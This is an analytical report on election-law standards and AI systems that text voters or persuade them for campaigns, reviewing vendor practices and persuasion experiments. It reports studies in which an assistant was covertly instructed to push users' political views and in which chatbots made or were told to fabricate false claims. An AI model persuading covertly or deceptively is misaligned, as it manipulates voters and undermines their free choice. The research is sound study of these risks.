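# Election law standards and AI systems that persuade voters or act for campaigns

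## Background: international election standards and the AI systems campaigns use

International election standards are the treaty provisions, court judgments and agreed guidelines that set out what makes an election democratic. Some are legally binding on states, while others are advice that governments have promised to take into account. Most date from between 1966 and 2002, when campaigns relied on canvassers, posters and airtime, and auditors could add up what they spent.

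Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that a growing number of candidates were using AI systems to text voters, and that such systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day. To apply election standards to one of these systems, a lawyer or election official first has to decide whether it is an advertisement, a volunteer, an item of spending or some mix of these, and the standards only partly settle that question.

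### The standards and their legal weight

The Carter Center, a US organisation that observes elections, distinguishes three levels of authority in its *Summary of Election Obligations and Standards for Electoral Transparency*: treaties, political commitments such as declarations, and interpretive documents, in which a court or treaty body explains what a treaty means. The same principle often appears at more than one level, and a government that ignores it may be breaking the law or a political promise, depending on the level.

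The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, has the widest reach. Its Article 25 gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, to vote and stand in genuine periodic elections, and to have access to public service. EODS, an EU-funded project that supports election observers, explains in *Chapter 4 Universal Instruments* that such treaties bind the states that become parties to them, subject to any reservations and declarations those states attach. The United States is a party but declared that Article 25, among others, is not self-executing, so a voter cannot sue in an American court on the basis of that article alone.

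Article 25 does not mention campaigning. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, addressed it in *General Comment 25* (1996). A general comment is a committee's official explanation of what a treaty obliges states to do, according to *CCPR General Comment 25*, an entry in the Bayefsky collection of UN human rights documents. The Committee wrote that voters should form their opinions independently, without violence, compulsion, inducement or "manipulative interference of any kind". It accepted reasonable limits on campaign spending where disproportionate expenditure for one side would undermine voters' free choice or distort the democratic process. It also held that Article 25 depends on the freedom to campaign and to advertise political ideas. An AI system that argues with voters could therefore count as campaigning, which the Committee protects, or as manipulative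 interference, which it rejects. The comment does not bind states by itself, but a government that departs from it has to explain why to the Committee, which reviews its reports.

In June 1990, at a Copenhagen meeting of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (now the OSCE), governments made political commitments on elections that no court enforces. The *Document of the Copenhagen Meeting of the Conference on the Human Dimension* (1990) commits them to hold free elections at reasonable intervals, let parties compete on a basis of equal treatment, give all contestants access to the media without discrimination, and invite observers. Its passage on campaigning lists administrative action, violence and intimidation as dangers, but not persuasion by a private rival.

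Europe also has a binding treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies. Article 3 of Protocol 1 commits states to free elections by secret ballot, under conditions that ensure "the free expression of the opinion of the people" in choosing the legislature. EODS points out in *Chapter 8 Europe* that the wording puts a duty on states and mentions no individual right. The Court has nonetheless derived from it a right to vote and a right to stand for election, beginning with a Belgian case in 1987.

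According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 3 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), prepared by the Court's registry, the article covers the choice of a legislature, including the European Parliament and Italy's provincial councils, but generally not municipal elections, referendums or presidential elections. States have wide discretion in how they run elections. When they restrict electoral rights, the Court mainly checks whether the restriction is arbitrary or disproportionate and whether it interferes with the free expression of the people's opinion. The Court has also stressed that the article was not meant to be a complete electoral code. A candidate who blamed a loss on a rival's chatbot would have to show that the state had failed in its own duty, which would be difficult.

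Most of the detail is in advisory texts. The Venice Commission, an expert body of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union), adopted the *Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* in 2002. The Code rests on five principles: universal, equal, free, secret and direct suffrage. Under equal suffrage, it calls for equality of opportunity between parties and candidates, transparent campaign funding and, in certain cases, limits on party spending. Under free suffrage, it protects the voter's freedom to form an opinion, mostly by calling on the authorities to stay neutral over the media, billposting, demonstrations and funding. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly approved the Code in 2003, and in May 2004 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, called on states to take account of it when drafting electoral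 law. The Code is not a treaty obligation, but the European Court of Human Rights cites it, for instance in *Mugemangango v. Belgium* (2020).

The Commission's 2019 joint report with a Council of Europe directorate described how people use digital tools to suppress turnout, steal voter data, spread disinformation and shape opinions. Its 2020 study set out principles for using digital technologies in elections without breaching fundamental rights. *The Venice Commission's Digital Doctrine* treats these two texts and a third from 2024 as a trilogy.

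The third text is the Venice Commission's *Interpretative Declaration of the Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (the 2024 Declaration). The Council for Democratic Elections, a joint working group on elections within the Council of Europe, proposed it in December 2023. The drafters worked from comments by six rapporteurs, from Estonia, Iceland, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and Mexico. The working group approved it on 5 December 2024, and the Commission adopted it at its session of 6–7 December.

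The 2024 Declaration has a slightly different status from the 2019 and 2020 documents. The Venice Commission's list of main documents places it with the Code itself, as one of the Code's interpretative declarations, and puts the two earlier documents under a separate heading on digital technologies. The Declaration is therefore the Commission's official interpretation of the Code and, like the Code, is advisory. In places it goes beyond interpretation. The Commission wrote that it was proposing to expand the scope of the guideline on equality of opportunity, and that states must prevent and punish infringements of voters' freedom to form an opinion "including by private actors", a much broader duty than neutrality over billposting.

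| Text | Legal force | States it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 25 of the International Covenant | Binding treaty | Parties worldwide, including the United States |
| General Comment 25 | Official reading of Article 25, not binding in itself | The same |
| Copenhagen Document | Political commitment | OSCE states in Europe, Central Asia and North America |
| Article 3 of Protocol 1 | Binding treaty, with a court | Council of Europe states that have ratified the protocol |
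| The Code | Advisory, with political endorsement | Council of Europe states |
| Joint report (2019) and study (2020) | Expert advice | Council of Europe states |
| The 2024 Declaration | Advisory reading of the Code | Council of Europe states |

The only text in the table that covers AI in any detail is advice to European states, while the best-documented uses of AI to converse with voters come from the United States, which is outside the Council of Europe. American campaigns come under Article 25 and the Copenhagen commitments, which are both decades older than the technology. In its discussion of transparency, the Carter Center lists oversight of AI models among the gaps in public international law.

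### Campaign actors, persuasive AI and campaign agents

A campaign actor is any person or organisation that campaigns in an election: a party, a candidate, a private supporter or a third party. A third party is a person or group that campaigns for or against parties or candidates without being one. In the United States, the typical third party is a political action committee (PAC), which raises money and spends it on elections. An AI system works for a campaign actor, called its principal, but is not a campaign actor itself.

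Persuasive AI is an AI system used to change what people think or how they vote, usually through messages or conversation. A campaign agent is an AI system that takes campaign actions with limited human approval, for example by contacting voters, choosing whom to contact or buying advertising.

Persuasive AI and campaign agents are overlapping categories. If a press officer asks a chatbot for five versions of a letter about property tax, corrects one and sends it to a list that a colleague drew up, the chatbot is persuasive AI because she is using its text to win votes. It is not a campaign agent, since she and her colleague perform every campaign act. A campaign agent might instead receive the voter file and a goal, then rank the voters, text those at the top, answer their replies and drop those who seem unwinnable, without anyone approving the messages before they go out. This agent is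 also persuasive AI because it argues with voters. An agent that only texts supporters the opening hours of their polling station also takes campaign actions, but it changes hardly anyone's mind.

Campaigns more commonly use AI to draft copy than to target voters. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports on an online survey of 68 American campaign professionals, in which 59% used AI for drafting and 23% for voter targeting.

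The 2024 Declaration covers both kinds of system. It takes its definition of AI from the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". The press officer's letter is content, and the ranking of voters is a decision. The Declaration has no separate rules for systems that act. The closest it has is one sentence in which the Commission asks for specific rules on who is accountable for decisions that AI systems make. That sentence matters much more to a campaign whose system sends texts on its own than to the press officer, who signed off on the letter.

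### How a campaign texting agent works

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, described himself to CBS News as "personally pretty against AI". His campaign used AI chatbots to text voters anyway. Several American firms sell such services, which all follow much the same stages.

Clients of the startup Convos supply candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details, as Campaigns & Elections reported in *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. According to CBS News, the campaign loads approved material into a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT or Claude, and instructs it in how to engage voters. Vendors call this training, but CBS News' description is probably closer. Language models learn to write from a much larger body of text, so Deseret News' (2026) description of Convos' models as trained entirely on a candidate's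 website, past remarks or favourite talking points cannot be literally true. When a voter asks about something the approved material does not cover, the model may fall back on that larger body of text. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win sells organising tools to progressive campaigns, told NPR for its July 2026 report *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that he was staying away because a chatbot may give out false information and users can lead it to say "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

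The next step is the opening text, and accounts differ on who sends it. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who directs the Center for Campaign Innovation, told NPR that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first message and the AI replies only if the recipient answers. Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos, described to Campaigns & Elections an agent that sends the "starter texts" itself. A system that makes the first contact is closer to a campaign agent in the full sense than one that only replies. Convos advises campaigns to keep the opener short: one sentence, an introduction and a question. It encourages them to disclose the AI at that point but leaves the choice to them.

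The model then replies with no person in between. Tom Carroll, Convos' chief executive, promises an answer within 30 seconds in any language. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which works out to between 5 and 20 long conversations per thousand recipients. His firm's totals for the first half of 2026 look lower than that response rate, at 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per hundred texts. Convos' figures for the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court race give about the same ratio. Some people probably received several texts, and some replies are presumably too short to count as conversations. All these numbers come from vendors, who have an interest in them, though a vendor trying to impress clients would be unlikely to invent a rate as low as one in a hundred.

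The system also records what voters say, though they may think they are only asking questions. CBS News reported that the agents log what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Convos gives its clients detailed information on voters' most common questions, concerns and frustrations, according to Deseret News, and NPR found campaigns using such data to shape later messages.

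The last stage, when a person takes over, is the hardest to define. A staff member can in principle step into any thread. At thousands of conversations a day and 30 seconds a reply, nobody can read each exchange as it happens, so the software or the voter would have to flag the ones that need attention. Neither Campaigns & Elections nor NPR describes a fixed point at which a human must step in. Convos honours opt-outs, and its system can recognise from context that someone wants the messages to stop, but this does not help someone who has received a wrong answer and believes it.

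### How far the practice had spread by November 2026

NPR found it difficult to establish how many campaigns were using generative AI to text voters, partly because the clients prefer not to discuss it. Santalucia attributed their silence to candidates guarding their "secret sauce" and to uncertainty about how the public will react. The best single indicator is Convos' own client list, which grew from 10 campaigns in 2025 to roughly 50 by July 2026, against a target of more than 100 for the year. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, expected every House and Senate campaign to send texts in 2026, which would mean several hundred races, not counting state and local ones. Texting was thus nearly universal, but only a minority of campaigns used AI to converse with voters, and in late October CBS News still described campaigns as experimenting with it.

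Less visible uses of AI were routine. In the survey Greenwood reported, 87% of the professionals used AI daily or several times a week, mainly for production, research and news monitoring, and a third worked without any AI policy. The sample was weak, with 68 volunteers responding online, but the pattern fits what the vendors describe.

Republicans adopted AI faster than Democrats. Axios reported in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* that 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic consultants used AI daily, according to a spring 2026 survey by their professional association. The Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini. Axios attributed Democrats' caution to worries about privacy and jobs. Wilson pointed to AI's environmental footprint and its effect on unions, which trouble Democratic voters more.

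The Republican lead in AI does not necessarily mean that the party reaches more voters. Much of what Axios lists on the Republican side does not contact voters: Aaru and MiroFish simulate public opinion with artificial voters, and EyesOver scans social media for trends. One Republican operative described AI agents that phone voters as a future development. Two of the best-documented texting efforts of 2026 worked for the Democratic side, for Parsi's campaign and the Democrat-aligned PAC in Wisconsin. *A New Survey Tackles the Question* (Greenwood, 2026) summarises a survey of 1,545 voters that the Center for Campaign Innovation published after the election. More respondents reported hearing from Democrats than from Republicans on all 12 channels, usually by two or three points. The largest gap, 44% to 36%, was in reminders to vote early. The survey measures what people remember, and most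 of the gaps are small enough that they could partly be noise, but a Democratic lead on every channel is hard to reconcile with the idea that the party with more AI reaches more people.

### Three questions for a texting agent

A regulator who applies the standards to a texting agent has to ask whether the contest is fair, who is speaking and who pays.

Fairness concerns both rivals and voters. The Code ties equality of opportunity to things a state can allocate or cap, such as airtime, public funds and spending, and an AI agent that does the work of a thousand volunteers is none of these. Such an agent could give an advantage to whoever buys the best system, but it could also help a candidate like Parsi, who was running against an incumbent in a safe Republican state. For voters, the test is whether the persuasion amounts to what General Comment 25 calls "manipulative interference". Early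 research suggests that conversations with AI systems do move votes, and much depends on how strongly.

A voter may know that a message comes from a machine but not who the machine acts for, or the reverse. The Venice Commission wrote in the 2024 Declaration that voters should learn when they are dealing with an AI system, and separately that online electoral advertising must identify its sponsor. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose the use of a virtual assistant in the first message. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who was getting up to five political texts a day, told NPR that even with an AI that claimed to give her good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that."

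Every campaign finance system already covers who pays for campaigning. The Code requires transparent funding, and both it and General Comment 25 allow limits on spending. Both treat money as the measure of how much campaigning someone can do. When a PAC hires a vendor to run an AI system, there is still an invoice. But a supporter who runs an agent from a home computer may reach thousands of people while spending almost nothing, and a financial return will show only the spending.

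## How strongly AI systems persuade voters

An AI agent that texts thousands of people at almost no cost matters to an election only if it changes what some of them think or do. Proposals for legal duties on such systems should start from the experimental evidence, which at first seems contradictory. A few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can shift people's opinions more than political advertising usually does, but eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued a political case barely shifted them.

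### Voting intentions

The experiments closest to a real campaign took place around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published them in *Nature* in December 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. According to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers recruited 2,306 US citizens before the US election, asked how likely each was to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and randomly matched them with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. They told the model to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the other person's views.

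Talking to a chatbot slightly strengthened the preference of people who already supported its candidate, and had a larger effect on people who opposed that candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary for *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the typical shift at two or three points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is small but larger than the average effect of an advertisement.

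The effect was larger outside the United States. According to The Spokesman-Review, about one in ten voters in Canada and Poland said they had moved from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, compared with one in 25 Americans. Few Americans probably still had an open mind about Trump and Harris. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that a chatbot raised support for a US ballot measure, on which opinions were presumably less settled, by nearly 15 points among sceptics. Referendums may therefore be more exposed to persuasive AI than presidential races are, and Article 3 of Protocol 1 generally does not cover either kind of vote.

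These experiments measured what people told researchers right after the chat and did not track how they voted. Participants had also agreed to talk with a system they knew would try to persuade them, unlike a voter who gets an unexpected text.

### Facts, true and false

*Science* published a much larger set of experiments the same week. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 British political issues in more than 91,000 conversations. UK adults from an online survey platform rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average chat lasted nine minutes.

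GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinions 41% further in conversation than with a single 200-word message. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a different experiment that seems to contradict this. Opposing arguments moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, and dialogue and tailoring did no better than one basic argument. But the researchers kept the facts and claims identical in every group and changed only the presentation, so conversation should have had no advantage if it persuades mainly by having room for more facts.

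The *Science* results support this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions and measured what each change added.

| Change | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
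| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

The last row is relevant to lawmakers who worry mainly about microtargeting, the practice of fitting a message to each voter. Microtargeting made the model more persuasive, but by much less than telling it to argue from evidence. Strategies that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

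Many of the extra claims were wrong. The researchers used an AI system with web search to rate the claims, and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points, but that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In the *Nature* experiments, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stay factual.

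The persuasion does not seem to come from false claims, though. When the team told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A rule against false statements would spare voters some errors, but would probably leave the system almost as persuasive as before. The rule would also not cover selective arguments. A senior researcher on both papers said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

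Like the *Nature* team, these researchers measured the opinions of paid participants. Policy positions are also easier to shift than a choice between two famous candidates, so the figures of 10 or 15 points should not be used directly to forecast votes.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Campaigns could always hire skilled people, so it also matters for election law whether AI can do anything they cannot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and the researchers did not tell them which.

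The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also outperformed ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points. None of the 275 people assessed individually in the first two experiments scored above the AI average.

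The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' persuasiveness rose by one point, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Limiting the AI to roughly human message length and speed worked much better, eliminating its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters. Debaters typically wrote 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims very closely predicted the persuasive effect, so the AI's advantage appears to lie mostly in how much it can say. Recipients' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost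 unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

These findings apply to typed conversations between strangers, where nobody could draw on an existing friendship. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they may do better. The ban on pasting prepared text also slowed the humans down.

### From opinions to actions

A person's opinion affects an election only if they vote. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. They counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and clicked to sign. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7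 in the second.

Instructing the model to supply information about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of techniques, including appeals to emotion and help with planning the next step, raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signatures came mainly from those who already did. Campaigns call these two effects persuasion and mobilisation, and an AI system seems able to produce both.

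In the last of the four experiments with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023.

Voting takes more effort than giving away part of a £1 bonus or filling in a web form. Participants in both studies were also already at a screen and paid for their attention. The experiments show that AI can get people to act, but the size of its effect on turnout is still unknown.

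### Persuasion in ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people talk to a chatbot about whatever they like. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups. One group kept the normal assistant. A second got a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the normal assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

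The covert version moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ), a barely detectable effect. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert version would have changed about one vote in 100, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have changed 21 in 100.

Much of the gap came from exposure, since only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the study. Even so, the assistant raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations.

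Differences in exposure cannot fully explain why the covert mentions persuaded people less than the open chat, because people whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more arguments and were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were also weaker messages, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Timing also explains some of the difference, since the researchers measured the open chat's effect within minutes, while most of the covert mentions were days or weeks old. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, still under a third of the open one.

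The covert group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company whose assistant tried harder to persuade users would risk losing customers.

The experiment's results could be too high because the researchers chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. The results could also be too low because the researchers kept the covert instructions mild and did not train a model specially to persuade. They measured opinions on a policy, not votes, although the test ended only weeks before the midterms.

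No field experiment appears to have linked conversations with a campaign's AI to whether or how people voted. The large natural field experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues cite dates from 2007 and is about matching gifts to a charity. The closest evidence on real voters is about ordinary text messages, which raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*.

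### Why the results fit together

The survey experiments measure what happens once a conversation begins, while the field experiment measures how often people start one. Survey researchers assign the topic and pay participants for their time, but outside surveys most people avoid the subject. According to company figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. Hackenburg and colleagues anticipated this problem in *Science*, describing people's attention as a "critical bottleneck" and doubting that they would sit through long political discussions unpaid.

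Persuasion also fades. The table lists the experiments in which researchers followed up with participants. The one about social media was a side test in which Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it.

| Experiment | Straight after the conversation | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o on British policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*) | Full effect | 36–42% of it left after one month |
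| AI in the contest with human experts (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders in the same contest | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, no longer detectable |
| Assistant that praised social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |

The number of votes a system changes is therefore roughly the number of people it contacts, multiplied by the share who really talk to it, the share of those it converts, and the share of the effect that lasts until polling day. The survey experiments found high conversion rates. In practice, the share of people who really talk to the system is usually tiny, and how much of the effect lasts depends on how long before the vote the conversation took place.

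### A paid texting campaign

Texting is one of the few ways a campaign can start a conversation itself, which partly solves the problem of getting voters to talk to an AI system. Vendors report 5 to 20 long conversations per thousand recipients, so a campaign that texted 100,000 people would have 500 to 2,000. If one in 25 of those people changed sides, as in the American experiment, the campaign would convert 20 to 80 people. At the Canadian and Polish rate of one in ten, it would convert 50 to 200.

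These estimates are on the high side, since some of the people who reply will already support the candidate and some converts will drift back. But each voter won over from the rival changes the margin by two votes. The 0.25-point effect on turnout would bring out 250 extra voters per 100,000, so a campaign that texted only its own supporters might gain more by reminding them to vote than by arguing with opponents. The petition experiments suggest that AI conversations could also be good at getting people to vote.

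Text messages are short, so a texting agent loses much of the advantage AI gets from writing more than a person would. But even when held to human length and speed, the AI was as persuasive as coached debaters, and a campaign can run thousands of such conversations at once. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that chatbots cost less per persuaded voter than traditional methods, though traditional methods reach more people for now. In a national race, other influences on votes would normally outweigh an effect of this size, but it could decide a close local contest or a ballot measure that few people have thought about.

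### An assistant people use every day

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). An assistant reaches far more people than any texting campaign, but its users rarely talk about politics. The field experiment suggests that an assistant secretly instructed by its maker to favour a party would shift opinion slightly and irritate some customers. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even a small shift across millions of users could matter in a close election.

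The risk is different for people who ask an assistant how to vote. They started the conversation and want an answer, so they are much closer to the participants in the survey experiments. They are few, but they are exposed to something close to the full effect measured in those experiments. McQue found chatbots that recommended candidates and gave wrong facts about voting. An assistant can also help these people without pushing them. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who had no party affiliation. A chatbot that explained where the parties stood on each user's priorities had large effects on knowledge.

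### When both sides use AI

None of these experiments let the same voter talk to both campaigns' systems. The *Nature* chatbots moved people in either direction, so two equally persuasive systems that reached the same voters would probably cancel out much of each other's effect. Those voters would end up with more information, some of it false.

The outcome would then depend on the remaining differences, of which reach is likely to be the largest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Gaps in model quality may be easier to close. In the *Science* experiments, a small open-source model with a second model to pick its replies persuaded at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which suggests that a poor campaign's AI could be nearly as persuasive as a rich one's.

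Each side can also attack the other's chatbot as politically biased. In an experiment on economic misconceptions, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*). In another experiment, telling people only that AI wrote a message did not significantly change how persuasive it was (Gallegos and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*).

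If both campaigns rent the same model, its developer gains influence over both. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even when every campaign has equal access to the best systems, the companies that build them could tilt an election by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

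## Persuasion and manipulation: the voter's freedom to form an opinion

International election standards protect the way a voter forms an opinion, but they set no limit on how persuasive a campaign may be. An AI system may therefore change voters' opinions more than champion debaters do and still leave them entirely free, while a system that persuades hardly anybody may interfere with their freedom. The main difficulty is determining what, other than strength, makes an influence manipulative.

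### What the standards protect

In paragraph 19 of General Comment 25, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that voters must be free to vote as they wish, in elections and referendums, without "undue influence or coercion of any kind", and that they should be able to form opinions independently, free of manipulative interference. The change from "must" to "should" suggests that the Committee was surer about protecting the vote than about protecting the thinking behind it. The Committee defined neither undue influence nor manipulative interference. But it wrote in paragraph 8 that citizens take part in public affairs by exerting influence through public debate, so influence alone cannot be wrongful.

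The 2024 Declaration interprets guideline I.3.1 of the Code, on the free formation of opinion. Paragraphs 5 to 8 give voters a right to information that lets them make correctly informed decisions, and rights to browse privately and communicate confidentially online. They also call for data protection and a ban on political deepfakes. None of these paragraphs mentions manipulation by argument. The explanatory report, which the Venice Commission adopted with the Declaration, comes closest. It lists protection from "undue influence on voting behaviour" and warns of targeted messages that let parties "make different promises to different people".

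The Venice Commission's warning about different promises covers those made possible by the misuse of personal data, and the misuse is what infringes the voter's freedom. The explanatory report adds that most breaches of this freedom result from misused data. A campaign that tailors its messages using a lawfully obtained voter file is therefore not clearly at fault.

States must protect voters' freedom to form an opinion as well as refrain from interfering with it. According to a Council of Europe handbook on AI and human rights, the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to secure conditions in which people can freely form their opinions, during the campaign as well as on polling day. The handbook also says that governments have reached no clear consensus on which specific measures they must take against disinformation in elections.

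### Four tests for manipulation

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission's 2025 guidance on the EU's general law on AI, come closest to an official definition of manipulation. They describe manipulative techniques as ones that aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. Someone still has to decide which influences undermine autonomy. The law and the guidance point to four possible tests: whether the message is false, conceals something, exploits a weakness or bypasses reasoning.

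Falsehood is the easiest test of manipulation to defend, since a voter who chooses a candidate for an invented record has been deceived about that candidate. But the test covers a volunteer who misremembers an unemployment figure and misses an advocate who misleads with true statements. In EU consumer law, the Court of Justice has already held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. Limiting the test to speakers who know their statement is false, or don't care whether it is, would easily excuse the volunteer.

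A campaign that uses AI has a weaker excuse for false claims. In the *Science* experiments, GPT-4o became less accurate when the researchers told it to rely on information. An operator who gives a similar instruction can expect many false claims without knowing which ones, and this is closer to recklessness than to a lapse of memory. The European Commission takes a related view of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by accident. It may excuse them if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but not if someone uses the system in a sensitive setting, such as an election.

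The argument for treating concealment as manipulation is that people discount what they hear according to who is speaking and what that person wants. In one experiment, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it politically biased, which suggests that this defence works, but people cannot use it when the motive is hidden. However, an anonymous leaflet that makes a good case for a new bypass hides its author without manipulating anyone. It differs from a disguised bot because its reader knows that it is a leaflet. Concealment becomes manipulative when it hides the fact that someone is trying to persuade. The Venice Commission suggests that states could justify banning anonymous campaigning by parties and candidates, but does not extend the idea to private citizens. There may be good reasons to make campaigns name their sponsors anyway, but they do not depend on manipulation.

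The test of exploiting a weakness is aimed at messages that succeed only because the recipient is frightened, confused or ill. But most campaigning addresses people's worries. A candidate who talks to a pensioner about heating bills is using the pensioner's anxiety, and is also doing what a representative should do. The answer is to distinguish having a reason to vote for someone, such as high heating bills, from being less able to weigh reasons, for example because of dementia.

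Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act similarly covers only exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. In its guidance, the European Commission excludes loneliness and grievances that anyone might feel, though it accepts that exploiting them could break the separate ban on manipulation. This matters for conversational systems because they can discover that someone is lonely by chatting to them.

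Subliminal images, which appear too briefly for a viewer to notice, bypass reasoning completely, because the viewer has nothing to assess. The test of whether a message bypasses reasoning also partly explains the other three, since lies, hidden motives and exploited weaknesses all keep people from judging a message on its merits. Taken literally, though, the test would also count flags, campaign songs and good-looking candidates as manipulation. Voters can notice an anthem and discount it, but they can't discount an image they never consciously saw, so the test has to be one of degree. The European Commission sets a fairly high threshold, a "substantially reduced ability" to make informed and autonomous decisions.

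AI persuasion raises a new difficulty for this test. In the contest with debaters, the unrestricted AI instantly wrote long messages full of checkable claims. Such messages appeal to reason, but no ordinary reader could check every claim. Even so, the conversation is more like a very dense leaflet than a subliminal image, because the voter can stop, ask for a source or look something up later. That judgement would change if the designers had relied on the volume of material to stop people from checking it.

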